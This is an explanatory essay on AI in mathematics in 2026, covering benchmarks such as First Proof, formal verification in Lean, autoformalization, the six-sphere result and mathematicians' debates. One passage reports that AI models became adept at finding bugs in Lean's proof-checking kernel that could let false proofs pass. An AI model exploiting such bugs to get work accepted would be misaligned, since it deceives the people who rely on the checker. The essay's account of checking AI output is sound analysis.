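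First Proof reported that the leading systems had become much better at citing earlier work, but the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for their writing.

The announcement also says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. This is correct for the OpenAI model, which went from five to seven. ProofCouncil went from six to nine, a gain of three, or two if you credit it with the problem it never answered in June.

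With only ten problems, some of that improvement could be luck. A system with a 75% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, would get six or fewer right in about 22% of batches and nine or more in about 24%. The questions also changed between batches. Better base models and much lower costs make a real improvement likely, but these results don't show that ProofCouncil will solve 90% of a mathematician's lemmas.

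### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

First Proof uses problems that someone has already solved. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead tested AI on conjectures that mathematicians had left open in recent papers. They collected conjectures from preprints, most of them posted since February 2026, and used AI to filter out those already settled, which left 1,924. They then picked 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not count for more than the others.

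They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the full paper and web access. If it could not settle the conjecture, they tried GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then GPT-6 Astra Pro, giving each the earlier attempts to build on. The prompts contained no mathematical hints for particular problems. In the first prompt, they told the model that an honest "unresolved" was much better than a proof with a gap, but in the later ones they urged the models to keep trying. The median cost of an attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the model.

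The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures (about 63%), with 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the same model then checked each answer and accepted 84% of them, or about 105, which is a little over half of the sample.

Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a success rate, because no specialist checked the answers. A model may well miss its own mistakes. In the 2025 US Olympiad test, o3-mini gave its own proofs about 20 times as many marks as human judges did. Today's models are much better, but the second batch of First Proof included errors that only an expert would notice.

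Many of the answers would also have disappointed the people who posed the conjectures. The reviewing model classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two attempts as "off-the-shelf", meaning examples that any specialist would try. One was a graph with a single vertex. Such an example may refute a conjecture only because its authors forgot to exclude a trivial case. They could then correct the statement with a few words and still not know whether their idea was true. Some of the proofs followed easily from known results, and later preprints had already settled nine of the conjectures that the models proved.

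A random sample from recent papers also contains many questions that nobody has tried very hard to answer. For his test with Adamczewski, Bloom instead chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his Erdős site for their interest and difficulty. Each of five AI models had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

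The same model solved seven of ten First Proof problems but only two of 68 hard Erdős problems, despite having far more money to spend on each Erdős problem. The need to write formal proofs may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the choice of questions. Every First Proof problem has a human proof of a few pages, while the Erdős problems are those left unsolved after decades of human attempts and a year of increasingly successful AI attempts.

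### Work that the tests leave out

First Proof's organisers have always said that they test only the last stage of research, when someone has stated the question precisely and the necessary definitions exist. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues had no concrete proposal for testing the earlier stages, such as finding good conjectures and the right concepts. Two referees can usually agree on whether a proof is right, but the value of a new definition may become clear only years later, when other people have used it.

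Even within the last stage, the organisers do much of the work for the AI by choosing the lemmas. A mathematician with an unfinished paper has to work out which lemma would help and whether it is likely to be true. The team wrote that identifying the lemmas that are crucial steps in a larger work takes significant effort. Schwartz's problem also stated that the answer was √3, so the systems only had to prove it. A system that proves nine lemmas out of ten might therefore still be unable to write any of the ten papers they came from.

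The rules also exclude long exchanges like Ryu's with ChatGPT and Vakil's with Gemini, because the organisers could not separate the model's contribution from the mathematician's in such exchanges. First Proof's scores may therefore understate how useful AI is to a specialist who can spot a promising idea in a failed proof. They may also overstate how useful it is to someone who cannot, because the referees had to tell the good proofs from the bad.

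Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research* that a benchmark score and a claim to have solved an open problem are different kinds of achievement, not points on one scale. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May fits this view. It shows that AI can settle a famous open problem, but not how often a mathematician who asks AI to prove a lemma will get a correct proof.

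## How do mathematicians tell correct AI output from nonsense?

First Proof needed about 30 referees to judge 39 solutions in June. Nobody can arrange that for every AI-assisted paper, and bad ones were already a nuisance in April. Daniel Litt told Quanta Magazine that AI-generated nonsense was causing "a lot of pollution of the commons". Joel David Hamkins of the University of Notre Dame was "despairing of this ocean of slop" flooding the journals. Tao said that AI without validation is too unreliable for any serious application.

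The available submission figures cover other fields or all fields together, not mathematics alone. Dahl (2026), who manages the submission system ScholarOne, reported that journals using it received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The increase the year before was 17%, so journals received about 156 papers in early 2026 for every 100 in early 2024. If referees could only just keep up before, a lasting increase of a third would add four months' work to the backlog every year.

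Not all the extra papers are bad, and not all were written with AI. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* reports that submissions to one management journal, *Organization Science*, rose 42% after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while the quality of the writing fell. Editors rejected many papers at the first screening. Mathematics editors may find screening harder, because false AI proofs are often fluently written.

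In May 2026 arXiv, the site where mathematicians post most of their preprints, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain hallucinated references or other obvious AI-generated content, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). An invented reference is easy to detect, since anyone can look for the paper. The ban should discourage carelessness, but it won't stop papers that contain a false lemma and genuine references. The Leiden Declaration goes further, recommending but not requiring that authors supply formal proofs where feasible.

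### Three kinds of check

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator's score | Constructions that break the rules or fall short of the record | Mistakes in the evaluator, and whether something better exists |
| An expert's line-by-line reading | False steps, missing credit, results of no interest | Errors in steps that look routine |
| A formal proof | Any gap in the logic | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |

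A score is the quickest check, but it works for constructions and not for arguments like Ryu's, which need a reader.

Experts can read any kind of proof and judge whether it was worth writing. But they get tired and trust familiar-looking steps, as Jang and Ryu did when they published an LLM's faulty argument.

LLMs can do some of the checking, though they may be worse at grading proofs than at solving problems. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs, despite its gold-medal score. They had a model rewrite each proof in ordinary language as small blocks, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and then check the blocks one at a time. They tested this method on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected.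 It found significantly more of the errors than asking a model to read the whole paper. On AI-written competition proofs, both methods found around 90% of the errors. Such checks are therefore useful before submission, but a proof that passes may still be wrong.

### A short proof in Lean

A formal proof takes human judgement out of the individual steps. Here is a Lean version of the earlier proof that two odd numbers add up to an even number:

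```
import Mathlib

theorem two_odds (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : ∃ a : ℤ, m = 2 * a + 1)
    (hn : ∃ b : ℤ, n = 2 * b + 1) :
    ∃ c : ℤ, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b + 1
  rw [ha, hb]
  ring
```

- `import Mathlib` loads Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that Lean users share.
- `theorem two_odds (m n : ℤ)` names the theorem and introduces two whole numbers, m and n. The symbol ℤ stands for the whole numbers, including negative ones.
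- The `hm` line assumes that m is odd: there exists (∃) a whole number a with m = 2a + 1.
- The `hn` line assumes the same about n, with b in place of a.
- The next line, up to `:=`, is the conclusion, that m + n is twice some whole number c. The proof starts after `by`.
- The two `obtain` lines take the numbers a and b from the assumptions.
- `use a + b + 1` proposes a value for c.
- `rw [ha, hb]` replaces m with 2a + 1 and n with 2b + 1.
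- `ring` does the remaining algebra.

If you wrote `use a + b` instead, the last step would fail and Lean would report an error. You could also replace the whole proof with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) points out that a formal proof establishes its statement only relative to the axioms and assumptions it uses. Anyone who receives a formal proof should therefore check for `sorry` and for extra axioms, which a computer can list.

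A small program called Lean's kernel checks every finished proof, so a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also built one with a formal proof of its own correctness, which mathematicians used on the Riemann proof in November. He had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked.

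### When the formal statement is the wrong one

A larger risk is that the computer checks the wrong theorem. If you changed ℤ to ℚ, the symbol for fractions, in the conclusion of the example, the theorem would show only that m + n is twice some fraction. That is true of every whole number, odd or even, so the theorem would be worthless. Lean would still accept a proof of it, and the name `two_odds` would still suggest that it was the right theorem.

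In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, which takes much less time than learning to write proofs. They trained their colleagues with a game in which an LLM translated a theorem into Lean twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error.

Kevin Buzzard gives a more famous example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless Lean version uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement, so it is less dangerous than a mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove.

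Lean code sometimes omits a paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 of those 290 in which the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean theorem is only one of the conjecture's corollaries. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside such a paper could easily think its main theorem had been checked. Still, none of the three papers withdrawn over a sign error by mid-November had Lean code.

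Even a correct statement can be hard to read. In October the startup Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the harder ones carefully. He thinks Axiom's proof of the theorem is the best evidence that they are right. This is reasonable, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false.

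A Lean proof also does not show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, and found that the two do not correspond. They also proved that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though this does not prevent an expert from settling what a particular theorem means. Seven leading formalizers agree that the written proof is mostly incomprehensible, but they see little doubt that the solution is correct.

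### Autoformalization by late 2026

Until recently, people wrote nearly all formal proofs by hand. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his theorems, and at least 20 people worked on it until July 2022. With autoformalization, an AI system writes the Lean code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again until the proof passes. People may still write or correct the definitions and the main statement.

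In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. This completed a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges for formal proof, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). The model followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof and wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, while Mathlib has a little over two million after years of work by many people. Buzzard had been formalizing a more modern proof by hand, with a five-year grant of about £934,000. His project aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, according to *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026). When Buzzard tried to check Anthropic's code, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

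The method works for ordinary research too. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that he and his collaborators formalized a 145-page paper of his in about 36 hours, producing 270,000 lines of Lean. Barkallah and colleagues had estimated that the effort would take months or years of expert work, but that estimate was out of date by October.

Nobody can read code at that speed, so people concentrate on checking the definitions and the main theorem. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that AI had stated his own results correctly, though he describes himself as probably the worst student in the class. He and a colleague began in February 2026 and had two joint papers in Lean within a month. Taylor already knew exactly what his theorems should say, so someone unfamiliar with them would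 need longer.

### Can AI formalize "a significant fraction" of mathematics?

Tao told Quanta that for the first time it felt possible to formalize "a significant fraction of mathematics" with AI. The amount of code produced since then supports his view. In November, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a version of a standard reference on algebraic geometry. The original has about 7,500 pages, and the Lean version has about 16 million lines.

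In early December, Google DeepMind published formal versions of about 28,000 papers in mathematics and computer science, according to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026). This is a small share of the millions of papers in the literature, but no group of people could have formalized that many by hand.

The proofs in Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* pass Lean's kernel, but according to the project's site, humans still need to verify that the formal statements match the papers. The files are labeled as reviewed by AI agents, without any contact with the papers' authors. In 1,109 cases, about 4% of the total, the AI is recorded as having disproved a key claim. DeepMind warns that a recorded disproof does not mean the paper is wrong. For example, the AI may have dropped an assumption from a true theorem, leaving a false statement that is easy to refute.

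AI also does better when the definitions and lemmas it needs already exist. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources. Success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model could build the ones that Mathlib lacked. The Stacks Project release may therefore help, because later proofs in algebraic geometry can use its definitions.

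The code's usefulness is much less certain. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that received AI-written code for a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. Cleaning it up was more trouble than it was worth, so the team threw it away and started again, still with help from AI. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value either, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem. They support formalizing nearly all of mathematics, but only in libraries that people can read and build on.

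Asher wants to start on all known mathematics at once. He has a good case if the aim is to detect errors, because even ugly code can expose a false proof. The discarded sphere-packing code is evidence against his plan, though, if the aim is a library that mathematicians will use. Tao's prediction therefore already looks right for putting proofs through a checker, but people have confirmed the meaning of only a small part of the new code.

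### The six-dimensional sphere

On 23 August 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which answers a question Heinz Hopf raised in 1947. A complex structure lets you describe every small patch of a shape with complex numbers so that the descriptions fit together smoothly where patches overlap. The ordinary sphere has one, and mathematicians had ruled one out for spheres of every other dimension except six.

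Claude wrote the 108-page proof. Mohammed Abouzaid told Kakaes that it was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and Alpöge agreed. Bischoff and Howlett report in *AI solves 79-year-old math mystery of six-dimensional spheres* that experts reconstructed the argument within days. Philip Engel of the University of Illinois Chicago posted a clearer explanation on 27 August, and around the same time Boris Alexeev of OpenAI produced a formal proof in Lean. Abouzaid said that the formal proof was making mathematicians confident that the statement was true, but that the work of understanding Alpöge's proof and connecting it to the formal one had "just begun".

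Even here, someone had to interpret the formal statement. According to the description of Alexeev's code, plby's *HopfProblem*, the complex structure is compatible with the sphere's standard topology, meaning its shape up to stretching and bending. Hopf's question concerns the stricter notion of a smooth sphere. The difference does not matter in six dimensions because there, unlike in seven, any smooth shape with the sphere's topology is smoothly the same as the sphere. A specialist knows this, but a newcomer could not tell from the code alone that the question was settled.

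In *Complex structures on $S^6$*, Engel (2026) gives a self-contained 24-page proof that he drafted with ChatGPT and verified himself. He describes the new object as a family of four-dimensional doughnuts, one for each point of an ordinary sphere, with different shapes at three of the points.

That picture allows a quick check that would be hard to spot in 108 pages of formulas. To find a shape's Euler characteristic, you cut the shape into simple pieces and take the number of points minus edges plus faces, and so on. The result is 2 for the six-dimensional sphere and 0 for a doughnut. In a family like this one, you can add up the contributions. The doughnuts and two of the exceptional shapes contribute 0, and the third exceptional shape contributes 2, so the total matches the sphere's. Other shapes also have an Euler characteristic of 2, so Engel still had to prove that this one is a sphere.

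The picture also shows where the result contradicts earlier work. Kakaes reported that an influential 1996 paper had asserted that no such structure could exist, and that mathematicians now think the paper is wrong. The paper, *The algebraic dimension of compact complex threefolds with vanishing second Betti number*, claimed to rule out only complex structures that have a non-constant meromorphic function, roughly a complex-valued function that may become infinite in places. Claude's example has such a function, which sends each doughnut to its point on the ordinary sphere.

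Campana, Demailly and Peternell (2019) published a correction to their earlier paper under the same title. They had found that a lemma was "incorrect in general" and gave a new proof of the claim about the six-dimensional sphere. One step claims that a family of this kind cannot have a positive Euler characteristic. Claude's example has an Euler characteristic of 2, so the new proof must also contain an error. These specialists had corrected their own argument and still reached a false conclusion. They could not have got past the faulty step in a formal proof.

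A few experts apparently knew that the question was still open, but *Yet Another Family of Complex Structures on $S^6$* (2026) reports that a gap in the literature had hidden this possibility from most mathematicians. The paper grew out of an attempt to understand the new construction by repeating it in a related setting, which led, partly by luck, to more examples. *Combs and complex structures on the six-sphere* (2026) finds still others, which can vary in as many independent ways as you like. Both papers credit Engel's explanation. The formal proof made people confident, but the further mathematics came from people who understood why the construction worked.

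### Tao on proofs that nobody has digested

Tao's August 2026 essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, is about this gap between checking and understanding. He assumes that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research tasks and asks what mathematicians want from a solved problem. His answer has five stages:

1. Someone, or some AI system, finds a proof.
2. People or computers verify it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
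4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. It becomes part of the standard theory, in textbooks and reference works.

AI has greatly sped up the first two stages. The others depend much more on human attention, so Tao expects proofs to pile up at each one. Some already have on the Erdős problems site, which holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many of them, no expert has volunteered to check the argument and vouch for it. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs said they were not qualified to check them.

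AI could help with the explaining, but Tao warns that a proof can be too polished. When people write up a difficult argument, they tend to leave signs of where they had trouble, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. If the prose is smooth and every step looks equally easy, those signs are lost and the proof becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from".

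He accepts that journals might use AI to filter out papers with missing references or incoherent writing, but he wants human referees to stay. He also wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for explaining and refereeing.

His most concrete proposal is that authors should publish a result only if they can give experts a clear, correct and properly attributed talk about it. He would apply this even to results with a formal proof. This seems too strict for some results, since a formally proved lemma is safe to use whether or not anyone can explain it. Journals could instead publish such results and label them as not yet explained.

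For the six-dimensional sphere, Tao's test would have caused very little delay, because Engel had a clear explanation four days after the announcement. But Hopf's question was famous, and experts dropped other work to study the answer. Few of the 28,000 papers in DeepMind's collection, or of the proofs waiting on the Erdős site, will attract as much attention.

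## Whom does the feature quote, and where do they disagree?

Quanta Magazine's April feature quoted fourteen named mathematicians and one anonymous one, and it paraphrased two researchers at AI companies, Pushmeet Kohli and François Charton. In it, Tao spoke mainly about how much more mathematicians could do with AI, while most of the worries about understanding came from other people.

The table gives the main point each of them made. The last column includes some ties that the article does not mention.

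| Person | Affiliation | Main point in the feature | Tie to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terence Tao | UCLA | AI lets mathematicians study thousands of problems at once | Joint paper with Google DeepMind staff; access to AlphaEvolve |
| Daniel Litt | University of Toronto | AI is changing mathematics even by solving easy problems, but it also produces a lot of nonsense | None reported |
| Akshay Venkatesh | Institute for Advanced Study | Mathematicians may lose direct experience of understanding | None reported |
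| Jeremy Avigad | Carnegie Mellon | Companies want to combine machine learning with the precision of mathematics | None reported |
| Javier Gómez-Serrano | Brown | AI is becoming useful and usable | Joint paper with Google DeepMind staff; access to AlphaEvolve |
| Igor Pak | UCLA | ChatGPT is excellent at finding references, but AI won't touch some of the hardest problems | None reported |
| Johannes Schmitt | ETH Zurich | LLMs have become good conversation partners | Google gave money to his testing project |
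| Ernest Ryu | UCLA, on leave | ChatGPT sped up his proof | Works for OpenAI |
| Nicolás Libedinsky | University of Chile | AlphaEvolve's work would count as very creative in a person | Access to AlphaEvolve |
| Jordan Ellenberg | University of Wisconsin | AI found a structure the team had not asked for | Earlier joint paper with Google DeepMind staff; access to AlphaEvolve |
| Geordie Williamson | University of Sydney | Experiments now take minutes, but the craft may lose value | Earlier joint paper with Google DeepMind staff; access to AlphaEvolve |
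| Ravi Vakil | Stanford | AI lets mathematicians do things they had no time for | Joint paper with Google DeepMind staff; access to FullProof |
| Joel David Hamkins | Notre Dame | Bad AI papers flood the journals, and homework no longer works | None reported |
| Ken Ono | University of Virginia, on leave | AI helps research but threatens training | Works for Axiom |
| Pushmeet Kohli (paraphrased) | Google DeepMind | The company has worked on mathematics since 2018 | Works for Google DeepMind |
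| François Charton (paraphrased) | Axiom | He began using machine learning on mathematics in 2019 | Works for Axiom |
| Unnamed mathematician | "A leading research university" | AI may stop universities from producing new researchers | Unknown |

Nine of the fourteen have some tie to an AI company. Ryu and Ono draw a salary from one. Tao, Gómez-Serrano, Vakil, Ellenberg and Williamson have written papers with Google DeepMind staff. Those five and Libedinsky also got results from systems that were not public when the article appeared. Schmitt has the weakest tie, which is funding for his testing project.

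### What the ties may bias

Working at OpenAI doesn't affect whether a mathematician's proof is correct, and others can check it. Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, who had no part in Ryu's work with ChatGPT, reached the same theorem as Ryu and Jang, and anyone with the training can read the proof about hypercubes. Ties to AI companies matter more for claims that nobody else can check, such as how much time AI saved, how often it failed along the way and how good it will soon be. Gómez-Serrano's estimate of the time AlphaEvolve saved is one example.

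A company decides who gets access to its unreleased system, and probably prefers mathematicians whose problems suit it. Their results then look like evidence of what AI does for mathematicians in general. UC San Diego's article on the Leiden Declaration warns that corporate involvement may also lead people to study questions that AI handles well over ones that matter more. It adds that technology companies have strong incentives to overstate what their products can do.

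A person's ties to AI companies are a poor guide to what they told Kakaes. Ono works for Axiom but was among those most worried about students. Litt has no reported tie, yet he wrote that AI is very likely "bigger than the computer". Ryu started his experiment with ChatGPT months before he joined OpenAI, so his enthusiasm may have led to the job.

Mathematicians without ties to AI companies also have something at stake, because AI may devalue skills they spent decades acquiring. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, is unusually open about his interests on both sides. OpenAI has never paid him, but it gives him free use of its Pro models and early access to some of them, typically a few days before release. He also leads a group in Cambridge that studied how people prove theorems in order to get computers to do the same. LLMs now prove theorems without such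 insights, so the group has lost one of its main motivations. He points out that this gives him a reason to be against AI.

### Scale and understanding

Tao's case for AI in the feature is that mathematicians, who have usually studied one problem at a time, can use it to "solve thousands of problems at once and start doing statistical studies". He thought current models were good at searching long lists of problems for the easy ones, which is tedious work that people don't want to do. On this view, AI allows a kind of research that hardly existed before, such as trying one method on every open problem in a field to see where it fails.

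The test by Jenne and colleagues on 200 randomly chosen conjectures is an early study of this kind, and it only partly supports Tao. No group of people could have tried so many conjectures so cheaply. But many of the counterexamples were obvious, so people learned more from the study about AI, and about how carefully mathematicians state conjectures, than about the mathematics.

Venkatesh worries about how AI will affect the choices mathematicians make. He told Kakaes that there are "infinitely many ways to formulate any piece of math", and that human values govern which ones people choose. People learn which definitions are natural and which questions are worth asking by struggling with a subject. If AI does most of the work, fewer people will go through that struggle, and mathematicians will have less to guide their choices. Kakaes also quoted an essay in which Venkatesh argued that mechanical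 reasoning will change "not only how we do mathematics, but what it is". Venkatesh wanted mathematicians to renegotiate this among themselves and with society.

The hypercube in the Bruhat order supports Venkatesh's view, because it took mathematicians to recognise the structure and see why it was interesting. Vakil's paper supports the other side, since Gemini's proof improved his and his colleagues' understanding.

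Kakaes took Venkatesh's side, ending that part of the article with the remark that no poet talks seriously about using statistical regression to find the best sonnets. The comparison is a little unfair to Tao, because a theorem, unlike a sonnet, can be useful to physicists and engineers who don't care how it reads.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gave the most direct reply to worries like Venkatesh's, although he was answering a later declaration. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and no one person can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups, which spans thousands of pages and decades of papers. He thought it might take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret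 an AI system's output, and that this could help by forcing people to decide what is worth understanding.

Nguyen is right that no single mathematician understands everything they use. But whoever wrote each part of the classification understood it at the time and could answer questions about it, while there may be nobody who can do this for a long AI proof.

Whether AI helps people understand mathematics is partly a question of fact, and some mathematicians outside the feature have reported their own experience. Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, finds LLMs most straightforwardly useful for writing code, but he never spent much of his time on such technical work. He thinks that in 2026 some use of LLMs began to help his understanding more than it hurt, although the effect was "still relatively small". This is one person's impression from August, and models have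 improved since.

### Students who skip the exercises

The mathematicians in the feature agreed more about students. Tao said that AI can instantly solve many of the problems he and his colleagues assign, which may discourage students from "building up their mental muscles". Hamkins used to set a lot of homework but stopped, because AI writes a substantial fraction of what students hand in and he does not want to be "the AI cop". Ono saw "a rosy picture" for research but was deeply concerned about training at every level. The unnamed mathematician said that AI could speed up the work of today's researchers while preventing universities from producing new ones.

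Their argument depends on the idea that people learn mathematics by failing at it. Gowers gives an example from when he was about 11 and had just heard of Fermat's Last Theorem. He tried the case of cubes, where the claim is that two positive cubes never add up to a third. So he looked at the gaps between neighbouring cubes to see why none of them was itself a cube:

- The cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64, 125.
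- The gaps between them are 7, 19, 37, 61.
- The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18, 24.
- The next gaps are 6, 6.

He found that the same thing happens with every power. If you start with nth powers and keep taking the gaps between successive results, you eventually get n! over and over, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but when his teachers later covered such sequences, he understood them much better than he would have without those hours of play.

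Gowers did not know then that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. With a chatbot, he would have had the answer in seconds and might never have looked at the gaps. Students could always copy from a book or a friend if somebody had written up the solution, but AI will write one for almost any exercise.

Graduate training works in a similar way. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes how Peter Sarnak of Princeton trained Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026. Sarnak gave him a hard problem. When Tsimerman came back months later without having made progress, Sarnak said "Great" and gave him another. The aim was for Tsimerman to learn what makes hard problems hard. One of these problems, the André–Oort conjecture, became the subject of Tsimerman's best-known work.

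Hamkins has moved all graded work into the classroom. That deals with cheating, but a 50-minute quiz can't replace spending a week stuck on a problem. The feature offers no other remedy and gives no evidence about how much students' skills have suffered.

In August, students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) planned something more ambitious, a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would attack open problems with AI. Anthropic agreed to give them $1 million in computing credits. According to Kakaes, an open letter against the event attracted about 2,000 signatures, while another 2,000 people applied to take part or to judge. Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov got the two sides talking. Both AI companies that had offered money dropped out, and the organisers changed the task. Teams now look for new proofs of old results whose known proofs are long and hard to follow. They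 have 40 hours, and then some spend two months rewriting their work with mentors.

The new format partly addresses the worry about training, because students can't do well without understanding the old theorem and explaining the new proof. But it suits students who already know enough to judge what AI gives them, and does little for first-year students with exercises to hand in.

Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he expects AI to overtake mathematicians soon and fears preparing someone for a career that may not exist. His decision is considerate towards the students he turns away, but if many professors did the same, there would be fewer mathematicians even if his expectation proved wrong. By contrast, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos on YouTube, argued in October that there has never been a better time to become a mathematician.

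### The value of the craft

At the largest annual mathematics conference, in January 2026, Williamson told the audience not to react to AI with ignorance and fear. He also told Kakaes that he understood the fear. People have dedicated their lives to mathematics as a craft, he said, and there is some possibility that its value "may be greatly diminished in the future". These views are consistent, since learning about AI is sensible even if it turns out to be bad news.

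Tsimerman would feel the loss personally, because he loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it. He told Quanta that "the truth-and-beauty stuff" is there when you step back, but up close "you just want to win". He thinks many mathematicians feel the same, and that some might stop doing mathematics if machines always won.

Gowers has experienced some of this himself. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes him on two problems he had spent considerable time on before GPT-5.6 Pro solved them at its first attempt. He was glad to have the answers, but found it "not particularly pleasant to have the rug pulled out" from under him. Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student, reacted much more strongly in an essay that July, calling the Leiden Declaration "a well-muffled scream" and describing the creation of new mathematics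 as a spiritual act.

Others enjoy the new way of working. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro for routine work that would once have taken weeks, and felt like a conductor who no longer also had to play every instrument. He expects some colleagues to resist to the end, like John Henry, the folk hero who died racing a steam drill.

Nguyen replies to those who mourn the craft that technology has made many valued skills obsolete. Working out longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge that attracted large rewards, and now satellites do it for anyone. But sailors wanted to know where they were, and few cared about the calculation for its own sake. His comparison therefore works for people who use theorems, but not for the many mathematicians, like Tsimerman, who care about the calculation itself and would lose the part they enjoy.

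In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026), a philosopher and mathematician at the DeepMind Institute and Carnegie Mellon, describes two models of mathematics that may help explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. On what she calls the checklist model, mathematics advances by proving the items on a list of major problems, so a machine that solves problems faster can only be good news. She calls the other model generative encounter. It treats mathematics as open-ended, with a direction that depends partly on human purposes and experience, so we can learn little about how well the subject is doing from a list of solved problems.

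### The Fields medallists' declaration

By September, the argument had moved well beyond what the feature describes. On 8 September, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Pierre Deligne, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

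The declaration says that companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and turning into textbook material. AI can now produce the solution without the rest of that process, so solved problems no longer work as a measure of the community's understanding. The medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for insight, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground".

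They also complained that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or references to the work those solutions build on. They said an idea from AI becomes part of mathematics only if mathematicians are willing to develop it.

The medallists wrote that LLMs "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", and that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine study. They object to what companies do with AI, whereas the older complaint was that it made too many mistakes to be useful. The declaration is therefore good evidence for the change of view that Quanta reported in April, even though its tone is so different.

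Tao, too, criticizes AI companies but has not turned against AI in research. Two days before the declaration, he wrote on his blog that the situation had deteriorated markedly and that companies were racing to build powerful, autonomous AI whatever its value to society. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier. Tao also leads the Society for Artificial Intelligence Research, a nonprofit that helped rescue the Mathathon.

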